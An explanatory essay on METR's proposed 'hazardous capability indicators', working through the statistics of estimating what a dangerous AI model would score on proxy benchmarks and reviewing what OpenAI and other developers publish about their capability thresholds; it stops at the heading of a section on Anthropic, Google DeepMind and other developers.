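# Hazardous capability indicators: estimating how an AI model would score if it had crossed a danger threshold

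## Capability thresholds, evaluations and METR's proposal to publish indicators

A hazardous capability indicator is a developer's published best estimate of how an AI model would score on a particular test if it had reached a dangerous level of capability. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards for any model that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon. Its indicator might be "85% on a test of laboratory protocols" (an invented figure), meaning that a model with this ability would probably score about 85%. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses AI systems for capabilities that could cause catastrophes, proposed the term in a template for company safety policies. The estimate is hard to make because, when a developer needs it, there is usually no model known to have crossed the danger threshold that could be tested.

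The industry-run Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first safety policies of this sort to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Forum also says these policies differ from ordinary risk management because a company has to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged.

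### Capability thresholds

Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical one for biology and chemistry. A model is at the "High" level if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The help must be counterfactual, meaning that it counts only so far as it goes beyond what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it, along with stricter security controls. A further level, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop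 a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI commits to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

That definition doesn't include a test score. OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how a severe harm could come about. The outcome that matters in these accounts is whether somebody ends up with a weapon, and a score is only evidence about that. A threshold set at 80% on some quiz would stay at 80% even after it turned out that models of no practical use to a novice could score 90%. Microsoft keeps its own thresholds qualitative for a related reason. METR quotes it as saying that they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the assessment of these risks is still young.

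The wording also varies between companies. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's counterpart to High concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience, and Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Because these thresholds concern helping different people, a score estimated for one company's threshold would need some adjustment before it could be applied to another's.

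### Proxy evaluation, uplift and elicitation

Testing OpenAI's threshold directly would require giving novices a model and seeing whether they produced a pathogen. No developer can do that, so developers rely on proxy evaluations, which are safe, repeatable tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI runs automated tests of this kind and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. These are scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold.

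The two biology proxies that matter most for METR's proposal are ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, which both test a model's grasp of laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* describes LAB-Bench as a very broad range of multiple-choice questions on whether a model would make a useful biology research assistant. Both proxies test ordinary laboratory knowledge, and it is an assumption that a good score indicates a dangerous ability. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which works with AI companies on these risks, says in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk is still an open question.

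A more direct measurement is uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with a model than with other tools. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which participants attempt important steps of a dangerous task either with the AI system or with only conventional research tools such as search engines. A developer can then define a threshold as a certain amount of measured uplift. OpenAI's High threshold is already defined in terms of uplift, relative to the tools available in 2021. But these trials are slower and more expensive than an automated quiz (OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its "resource-intensive" checks), and they still don't fully reproduce the dangerous task because participants work on harmless substitutes.

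Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools such as web search, repeated attempts, and further training so that the model stops refusing. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough. METR (2024) warned of this in an early example of an evaluation protocol, adding that even after some effort, nobody could be sure that much stronger capabilities would not emerge under other circumstances. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". An indicator such as "a dangerous model would score 85%" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also states how much effort testers would put into elicitation.

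### The template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a policy template for developers whose models trail the most capable ones. The document is undated, but METR presumably finished it between December 2024, the date of a Carnegie Endowment paper it links to, and April 2025, when it was already online.

Under the template, a developer at first runs only checks that take little effort. These are enough as long as its models stay below one set of scores on general benchmarks, stay below a second set on dangerous subjects (the "Pre-Hazard Thresholds"), and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer must investigate whether the model has reached a "Hazardous Capability Threshold", METR's name here for a capability threshold. It looks for tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do but this model cannot,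 even when testers try as hard as a malicious actor who has the model's weights and code. If the developer cannot show in this way that the model lacks the capability, it adds the safeguards or halts.

Indicators appear only later, in a passage on accountability, where the developer commits to publishing two kinds of score, along with a security roadmap and some other items. Early warning thresholds are benchmark scores set so that, if a model scores below them, "we feel confident it has not reached the Hazardous Capability Threshold". Hazardous capability indicators are benchmark scores and other signs that give the developer's "best estimate of a model's performance" if it had reached that threshold. The early warning threshold is presumably the lower number, since it is cautious by design and the indicator is a central estimate.

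In METR's proposal, safeguards depend on the search for tasks that the model cannot do. The indicator is published for outsiders to read, and a model reaching it creates no obligation.

### The blanks

The template's Pre-Hazard Thresholds include a table of benchmarks for the dangerous subjects. METR left the threshold scores blank for each developer to fill in and put reference scores beside them.

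| Subject | Benchmark | Threshold score | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | blank | 79% human expert; 73.1% o1-preview (post-mitigation, consensus@32); 57.4% GPT-4o (consensus@32) |
| The same | BioLP-bench | blank | 38.4% average expert; 33% o1 (post-mitigation, pass@1); 20% GPT-4o (pass@1) |
| Cyberoffense | eyeballvul | blank | F1 of 14.1% Claude 3 Opus; 13.1% Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) |
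| AI research and development | LiveCodeBench | blank | 48.8% Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original, pass@1) |

"Consensus@32" means the model answered each question thirty-two times and the testers took its most common answer, while "pass@1" means a single attempt. "Post-mitigation" means the model already had its safety measures. The testers therefore elicited the models differently even within the two biology rows. F1 is a combined measure that penalises both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms.

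Choosing a pre-hazard threshold is fairly easy. METR wants it "significantly below human expert performance and reference models", so a developer could set it at 45% on ProtocolQA and defend the choice. If 45% is too low, the result is an unnecessary round of testing.

METR supplies no table of hazardous capability indicators for the same test. An indicator is a best estimate of how a dangerous model would score, so it can be too low or too high, and the reference scores do not settle it. Human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and o1-preview scored 73.1%. Matching the experts would not show that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the experts' score measures what experts know, while the threshold concerns what a novice can do with help. A dangerous model might score 79%, but a model might also score 95% and still be of little use to someone with no lab experience.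 On BioLP-bench, the average expert scored only 38.4%, which leaves more than sixty points above the experts, and an indicator could in principle fall anywhere in that range or below it.

Neither biology row contains a score from a model past the danger threshold either. METR notes that OpenAI had rated o1-preview at "medium" risk. That was one step below High on the scale OpenAI then used. The table gives a developer scores for human experts and for models below the threshold. The difficulty in setting hazardous capability indicators is using these scores to estimate how a model past the threshold would score, when no such model exists.

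### What publication is for

METR says publishing indicators is meant to make developers more transparent about how they interpret their thresholds and about their progress towards meeting future safety and security requirements. For example, an outsider who knows that the indicator is 85% and that the newest model scored 60% can see the gap and track it across releases. The template also has developers forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed the scores set for easier-to-run screening tests. Someone could make the same kind of forecast for an indicator to estimate roughly when a model would reach it.

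Publication also constrains the developer a little. If the next model scored 84%, a company that had published nothing could decide after seeing the result that 84% is unremarkable on a multiple-choice test. A company that had published an indicator of 85% could still raise it to 92%, and might be right to if new evidence showed that harmless models score in the eighties. But under METR's wording, it would have to record the change in a changelog and justify it publicly. The company could still revise the figure for self-serving reasons, but doing so silently would breach the policy.

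To compare a model's score with an indicator, outsiders need to know how the developer ran the test. An indicator that assumes thirty-two attempts per question, for example, is of little use if readers can't tell how many attempts the model had. Company reports often give too little of this detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared such reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA result.

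### What became of the proposal

METR has not pursued indicators by name. Its list of posts, which runs into autumn 2026, includes none about them, and its *Published company policies* still describes the template as "illustrative only". METR's December 2025 survey identifies nine common elements in the twelve company policies, and publishing indicators is not one of them.

Two developers have adopted rules that resemble the cautious half of the proposal. Magic, which builds coding models, set 50% on LiveCodeBench as the score at which it would introduce a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations. G42, which wrote its framework with METR and the nonprofit SaferAI, presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. Both rules help a company decide that a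 model is still far from danger, but neither includes an estimate of what a dangerous model would score.

The law has moved closer to addressing how a model past a danger threshold would score, but it does not require developers to give a number. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. To make that tier measurable, a company needs some idea of how a model in it would score on tests, which is nearly what an indicator is. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

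METR wrote a second template around the European code. An early version referred to "quantitative and qualitative risk indicators" for each category of risk. The version of 13 August 2025, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), contains a concrete rule for biology. By then, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached the company's biological threshold. The rule presumes that any model that scores similarly to these models on biological proxy benchmarks is also in the dangerous tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise.

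METR revised the draft on 18 November 2025. The new *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) keeps the biology rule, and METR adds that the document does not represent what METR would recommend if there were no regulatory requirements. Both versions avoid the problem for cyberattacks by defining the tier by a test result. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The November draft adds a second tier at forty hours.

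For biology, the rule improves on guessing how a hypothetical model would score by using the scores of real models. But the three companies had concluded only that their models "may have reached" the threshold. Their scores therefore mark the point at which developers could no longer rule out the danger, and a model that actually enables a novice might score much higher.

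## How an indicator differs from an early warning threshold

METR defines the early warning threshold with the phrase "feel confident" and the indicator with "best estimate." These phrases don't specify how confident a developer should be or which models the estimate is about. Defining the two scores in terms of probability requires specifying both the confidence level and the models.

### Three scores and one probability

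If every model past a capability threshold took the same test, including models that nobody has built yet, their scores would vary because the models differ and because any test involves some luck. The indicator is the centre of this distribution, which in the simplest case is the average. The early warning threshold is a low quantile of the same distribution, a score that only a small share of these models fall below. If the developer sets that share at 5%, 95 of every 100 of these models would score above the threshold and set off the warning.

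A rule-in score is a high quantile of the scores of models that have not crossed the danger threshold, so such a model rarely exceeds it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes "rule in" and "rule out" thresholds as scores that imply high confidence that a capability is or is not present, respectively. In those terms, an early warning threshold is a rule-out score.

With S for a model's score and C for the fact that it has crossed, the definitions are:

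- Indicator: the average of S, given C.
- Early warning threshold t: the probability that S is below t, given C, is 5%.
- Rule-in score r: the probability that S is above r, given not C, is 5%.

Laboratory scientists already compute something like a rule-in score. To decide whether a scanner has detected iodine, they scan samples that contain none and put the cut-off about 1.645 standard deviations above the average reading, so that only about 5% of blank samples exceed it. *Evaluation of iodine detection and quantification limits in photon-counting CT* calls this cut-off the limit of blank. A developer could set a rule-in score the same way by testing harmless models, since plenty exist. Unlike blank samples, though, harmless models keep getting better at tests, so a rule-in score based on last year's models may be too low for this year's. Developers can't use this method for the indicator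 or the early warning threshold, because both describe models past the danger threshold and there are no such models to test.

A developer usually wants to know the probability of C given S, which is the chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold given its score. None of the three scores is that probability. Most crossed models might score above 54, but if many harmless models do too, a score of 55 is only weak evidence of a crossing. Calculating the probability also requires a prior, which is how likely the developer thought a crossing was before running the test.

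Doctors face the same problem when they interpret a positive test result. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) sets out the standard calculation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result among people with the disease, divided by its probability among people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For an exact score, the heights of the two score distributions at that score replace the two probabilities.

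### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose models that have crossed the danger threshold score 70 on average and other models score 45. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall within ten points of the group's average. Before testing a new model, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it has crossed the threshold.

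The indicator, which is the estimated score of a model that has crossed the danger threshold, is 70. An early warning threshold that misses 5% of such models is 53.6, or 1.645 standard deviations below the indicator. At that level, 20% of harmless models also exceed the early warning threshold. A rule-in score that only 5% of harmless models exceed is 61.4.

The model scores 60, which is ten points below the average for models that have crossed the threshold and fifteen above the average for harmless ones. A model that has crossed is 1.87 times as likely to get this score as a harmless one. The prior odds that the model had crossed were 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying them by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.47, or a 32% chance that it has crossed. If it had scored 70, the likelihood ratio would be about 23 and the chance 85%.

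These answers depend heavily on the prior:

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of having crossed, prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.6 (early warning threshold) | 0.37 | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| 60 | 1.87 | 9% | 32% | 65% |
| 61.4 (rule-in score) | 2.7 | 12% | 40% | 73% |
| 70 (indicator) | 23 | 55% | 85% | 96% |

Two people can therefore agree that the indicator is 70 and still disagree about whether a model that scores exactly 70 has crossed the danger threshold. Only 5% of harmless models score above the rule-in score of 61.4, but at a prior of 20%, a model that scores exactly 61.4 is still more likely to be harmless. This is because harmless models were four times as probable to begin with, and most crossed models would score higher than 61.4. A stricter rule-in score of 68.3 is exceeded by only 1% of harmless models, and at the same prior, a model with that score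 has a 79% chance of having crossed.

The prior matters at the lower end too. If an outsider learns only that the model scored below 53.6, the chance that it has crossed falls from 20% to 1.5%, which seems a fair reading of "feel confident". But a developer who already thought a crossing was 80% likely would still put the chance at 20% after the same result. That is too high for the developer to feel confident, even though the threshold misses only 5% of crossed models.

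A score below an early warning threshold can also be stronger evidence than a score above it. A score below 53.6 divides the odds of a crossing by 16, while a score above it multiplies them by only about 5. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model report with the same asymmetry. Its evaluators decide in advance to treat a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, and a score above 60% as only minor evidence for it and a reason to test more.

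The 5% in the definition of an early warning threshold is a choice that should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a rule for tests that look for harmful outputs, and the same reasoning applies here. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. In the example, a cut-off of 53.6 suits someone who thinks a missed danger is about eleven times as bad as a needless precaution. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should act at 44.6, which is slightly below the average harmless model's score, and slightly more than half of harmless models would then set off the warning. The indicator stays at 70 for both people, because how bad each mistake would be doesn't affect what a dangerous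 model would score.

The average score of crossed models, which the developer has so far been assumed to know is 70, is in reality the figure in most doubt. Suppose 70 is the best guess, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Adding the square of this uncertainty to the square of the spread in scores around the average gives a standard deviation of the square root of 200, or 14.1, for a crossed model's score. To miss only 5% of crossed models, the early warning threshold has to fall to 46.7. 43% of harmless models score above that, and such a score only roughly doubles the odds that a model has crossed.

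The indicator is still 70. A developer with good evidence and one who is mostly guessing could publish the same indicator, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from that number alone. Publishing an early warning threshold too would help if the reader knew the tolerated miss rate. A gap of 16 points between the two numbers would then imply a standard deviation of 10, and a gap of 23 would imply one of 14.

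### Just past the line or well beyond it

METR refers to a model that "met" the capability threshold, which could mean a model that has only just crossed it or any model beyond it.

Suppose half the crossed models in the example have only just crossed and average 62, while the other half are well past the line and average 78. Each half has a standard deviation of 6. Together they still average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, but the indicator for a model that has only just crossed is 62. The early warning threshold falls only from 53.6 to 52.1 when it is computed for the models that have just crossed, because most of the low scores already came from those models. An indicator therefore depends more than an early warning threshold does on whether "crossed" means all models past the line or only those that have just crossed it.

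Medical researchers call the underlying problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first report compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and the test classified 97% of each group correctly. The second covered the general population, where many cases are close to the dividing line, and the test detected 72% of infections and correctly gave a negative result for 92% of uninfected people. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first report and 50% based on the second. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes the problem to the usual definition of a test's sensitivity, which doesn't specify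 which population of sick people it refers to. The phrase "models that have crossed" likewise doesn't specify which population of models it refers to.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives an extreme version of this in a formal model of dangerous-capability testing. In the model, every AI system has a true level of danger on a single scale, and testers estimate it as the most severe danger that any of their tests detects. Tests for dangers beyond the system's true level always come out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The probability of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−A), where A is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. For a system exactly at the threshold, A is zero and so is the chance of noticing. If sensitivity is a constant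 0.2 per unit of danger (an arbitrary value), the chance is 63% for a system five units past the threshold and 86% for one ten units past.

Exam boards have settled on setting the pass mark by the weakest student who still deserves to pass, because the average passing student doesn't show where the line is. Zieky and Perie give judges this instruction in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the American testing organisation ETS. *A Comparison* of methods for grading students' clinical skills shows two ways to apply it.

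That study, *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, set one cut-off at the average score of students whom assessors had rated as borderline, and the other at the score where the curves for passing and failing students intersect. In the worked example, the two curves intersect at 57.5, more than twelve points below the indicator. A score of 57.5 is equally likely to come from either group.

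For safeguards, the borderline reading is probably the right one, since a developer needs them as soon as a model crosses the danger threshold. The other reading uses the average score of all models that have crossed, which will keep rising as models improve and more of them are far past the threshold, even though the threshold hasn't moved.

Still, the first model tested that has crossed the threshold may already be well past it, because a developer's models could improve a lot between evaluations. METR's template calls for a full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model has used four times as much effective training compute as the last one evaluated. A forecast of the first score a developer will see from a model past the threshold should therefore be somewhat above 62.

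### This model improved, or whichever model crosses first

"How would a model score if it had crossed the danger threshold?" can refer to the developer's own model, made more capable until it crosses, or to whichever model crosses first. The answers are the same if all skills improve together, but differ when models have uneven skills.

Two hypothetical models take a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory protocols. The specialist, trained heavily on biology papers, already scores 80, but novices can't follow its instructions. To cross the danger threshold, it would have to become much better at guiding people, and by then its quiz score would have drifted up to 90. The generalist gives novices clear help but knows less biology and scores 45. It would cross after learning enough biology to score 60. In this example, the generalist is twice as likely to cross first.

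The specialist's developer should publish an indicator of 90 for its own model, and the generalist's developer should publish 60. A prediction about whichever model crosses the threshold first is the average of the two, with double weight on the generalist, which is 70.

Using 70 for both models would cause opposite errors, because the specialist already scores 80 and is harmless, while the generalist would become dangerous at 60. The figure of 70 is an average of two quite different possibilities, and nobody expects either model to score 70 when it crosses the danger threshold. The median of the same prediction would be 60.

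The answer to the question about a developer's own model also depends on how the model improves. If the specialist model's developer trained it on still more biology, it might score 97 on the quiz and remain harmless. An indicator of this sort therefore needs to come with an assumption about how the model will improve, such as "the same training recipe with more compute".

Under METR's template, any model with special training on chemical or biological data goes straight to the fuller evaluations. This deals with one kind of uneven model, but general-purpose models still differ from one another in ordinary ways, and an indicator based on another company's model would reflect those differences.

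### Several tests at once

Developers run more than one test, so they need a rule for combining the results. They can raise the alarm if the model exceeds the threshold on any one test, or only if it exceeds the threshold on all of them. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, medical statisticians call the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative".

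METR's template uses the any-one rule for its screening tests, since a model must stay below every listed score to avoid further evaluation. The all-tests rule also has a rationale, because if making a weapon takes five skills and each test measures a different one, a model that fails any test lacks a skill it needs.

The error rates differ greatly. Suppose every test uses the early warning threshold from the worked example, which misses 5% of models that have crossed the danger threshold and flags 20% of harmless ones. Suppose also that, within each group, a model's result on one test is unrelated to its results on the others.

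| Rule for raising the alarm | Crossed models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of two tests | 0.25% | 35% |
| Both of two tests | 10% | 4% |
| Any one of five tests | almost none | 66% |
| All of five tests | 23% | 0.03% |

If a developer publishes five thresholds, each with a 5% miss rate, readers still can't tell the miss rate of its policy as a whole, which could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 25%.

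Results from real tests are usually correlated. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in surveys of people with confirmed tuberculosis, 42% had symptoms and 41% had a positive sputum smear. If these were unrelated, 17% would have had both, but the surveys found 22%, because people with more advanced disease tend to show more signs of all kinds. Scores on laboratory quizzes for AI models are probably correlated too, because a generally stronger model tends to do better on all of them.

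Correlation pulls both rules back towards the performance of a single test. If two tests always agree, the second adds nothing and the error rates return to 5% and 20%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the limits in the other direction. With two tests, the any-one rule flags at most about 39% of harmless models, which is the sum of the tests' false alarm rates. The rule that requires both tests detects at least 90% of crossed models, which is the sum of the detection rates minus 100%.

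A developer could also average the scores. The average of two unrelated tests has a standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 10. An early warning threshold of 58.4 on the average would miss 5% of models that have crossed the danger threshold, and only 3% of harmless models would exceed it. Zieky and Perie agree that scoring of this kind tends to be more reliable, but they warn that it makes no sense for some subjects. Reading English very well doesn't make up for being unable to speak it. Likewise, knowing every protocol may not make up for being unable to explain any of them to a beginner, and an average would hide that weakness.

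Indicators combine even less well than early warning thresholds. By construction, half of crossed models score below 70 on each test. If the five tests were unrelated, only 3% of crossed models would reach 70 on all five, so a developer that waited for a model to match every published indicator would miss almost all of the dangerous models.

### Where the line is and where the model is

Any comparison between a model's score and an indicator involves uncertainty about both where the danger threshold lies on the test's scale and what the model's true score is. The true score is uncertain because a test result only estimates how the model would do on all the questions testers might have asked.

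*AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models on current Australian clinical policy. Its developers chose the pass mark themselves, originally 90% and later 95%, so only the model's score is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%, with an uncertainty interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval includes both pass marks, so the model doesn't clearly pass or fail under either. If it kept scoring 92.7%, the developers would need about 350 questions to show that it was below 95%.

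The threshold itself can be uncertain. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* used three standard methods to find the pass mark for one medical training exercise. The resulting marks ranged from 63.4% to 70.6%, and asking the trainees more questions would not have resolved that disagreement.

Zieky and Perie deny that a "true" cut score exists, because a pass mark reflects the judgement of the people who set it. That applies to one part of setting an early warning threshold, which is choosing how many models that have crossed the danger threshold it is acceptable to miss. It applies less well to an indicator. Once the developer has defined what counts as crossing and which models the estimate covers, the score such a model gets is a matter of fact, and the estimate can be wrong.

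The worked example shows how much each uncertainty contributes. Suppose the standard deviation of 10 within each group combines 8 points of real differences between models with 6 points of measurement noise (8² + 6² = 10²). A very long test could remove the noise. The table gives the share of harmless models that set off the warning in each case, with the threshold always set to miss 5% of crossed models.

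| | Average score of crossed models known to be 70 | Average uncertain by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 20% | 43% |
| Test with no measurement noise | 7% | 31% |

Perfect measurement would reduce false alarms only from 43% to 31%, while learning what scores to expect from models past the danger threshold would reduce them to 20%. Both would be worth having, but developers can get better measurement by writing more questions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends making some of those questions as hard as the critical level of capability and others within a margin of it, which requires an estimate of where that level is. More questions can't provide that estimate, which has to come from evidence connecting test scores to what people can do with a model's help.

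## What developers publish about their thresholds

The companies that build the models hold much of the evidence connecting test scores to real danger. They run the tests, see results for models they never release, and decide which results require stronger safeguards. They publish many scores but say much less about which scores would have worried them, or why.

### An audit of twelve safety policies

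In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety policies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that helped G42 write one of the twelve policies.

Their ideal policy starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. The company then turns this tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a test score, and one for a key control indicator (KCI), a measure of how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the KCI threshold. For example, a company might commit that once a model scores 60% on a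 test of laboratory protocols, outside testers must fail to get past its safeguards in at least 99 of 100 attempts (both figures are invented). The company should also describe how the harm could come about and use that description to explain why the pairing keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance.

Stelling and colleagues want these thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. A KRI threshold with a margin is closer to an early warning threshold than to a hazardous capability indicator, since it triggers safeguards before a model is likely to be dangerous. But a company can't tell how large its margin is without some idea of what a dangerous model would score.

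All twelve companies had low overall scores in the audit, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The audit covers risk tolerances and KRI thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation. The "best practice" column in the table gives the score a company would get if it matched the strongest of the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the audit | Best practice | Median company |
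|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

A typical company could greatly improve its governance by copying its rivals. Copying them could improve its risk analysis much less, because the industry's best practices combined score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but may need AI risk analysis methods that researchers are still developing.

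Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. A company that hasn't defined its risk tolerance can't derive a cut-off for action, though it could still publish an indicator.

The audit assesses what companies write, which may differ from what they do. Its scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, so a company could presumably gain credit for a badly derived number. The audit covers safety policies, but some of the most informative figures are in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models.

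At least one company responds to calls for numbers in its policy by arguing that no fixed set of metrics can yet indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. This is right if "indicate" means "show conclusively". But a company that releases a model after testing it has already judged that the scores and its other evidence are compatible with the model being safe enough. It must have some view of what worse results would look like, and it could publish that view as a rough estimate.

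### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI first runs its automated tests, which have indicative thresholds, on every model that the Preparedness Framework covers. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive" to gather further evidence, for example from laboratory studies or from experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model. The group then recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

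OpenAI links the finding that a model has not crossed a danger threshold to scores below the indicative thresholds. An indicative threshold therefore works much like an early warning threshold, since a lower score can clear a model and a higher one is a reason to look more closely. But OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score doesn't commit it to a particular finding.

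OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". High recall means that the tests miss few models past the danger threshold, and high precision means that most of the models they flag are past it. The framework gives no target for either, and it doesn't list the indicative thresholds or promise to publish them. OpenAI does promise to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property.

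The framework does give a figure for AI research. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator", because the company would observe the acceleration itself. OpenAI would not need a proxy test, but it could confirm a crossing only after the model had been speeding up research for months. OpenAI gives no score for the matching "leading indicator", a superhuman research-scientist agent.

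OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first models to go through this procedure. According to their system card, the Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Such verdicts are informative because they pair a set of scores with a decision, but readers can't tell whether o3 stayed below the indicative thresholds or exceeded some of them but was cleared on other evidence.

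The outside assessments in the same card have a similar gap. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. The failures on the hard challenges support this, but there were only four, and a model that could solve 30% of such challenges would fail all four about a quarter of the time. The card doesn't specify what result would have led Pattern Labs to a different conclusion.

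METR also tested o3 for this card. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and it did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk. OpenAI's summary doesn't include the task length that would have changed METR's conclusion. METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model.

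### OpenAI's planned revision

OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the April 2025 version seems to remain in force.

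In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the model appears to have reached that level before any such update.

The August post also sets a threshold in a different way, by comparison with a familiar model, as G42's rule and METR's European draft do. OpenAI now requires a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed at High for cybersecurity. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI compares a new model with Sol, so it's unclear whether a model that was better at hacking but worse at biology would meet the threshold.

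OpenAI has also begun to apply safety checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because new levels of capability bring complexity that is hard to predict. If such documents become normal, developers will need estimates of what dangerous models score even more than they do now, because they will have to judge how close a model might come to a threshold during future training.

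### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

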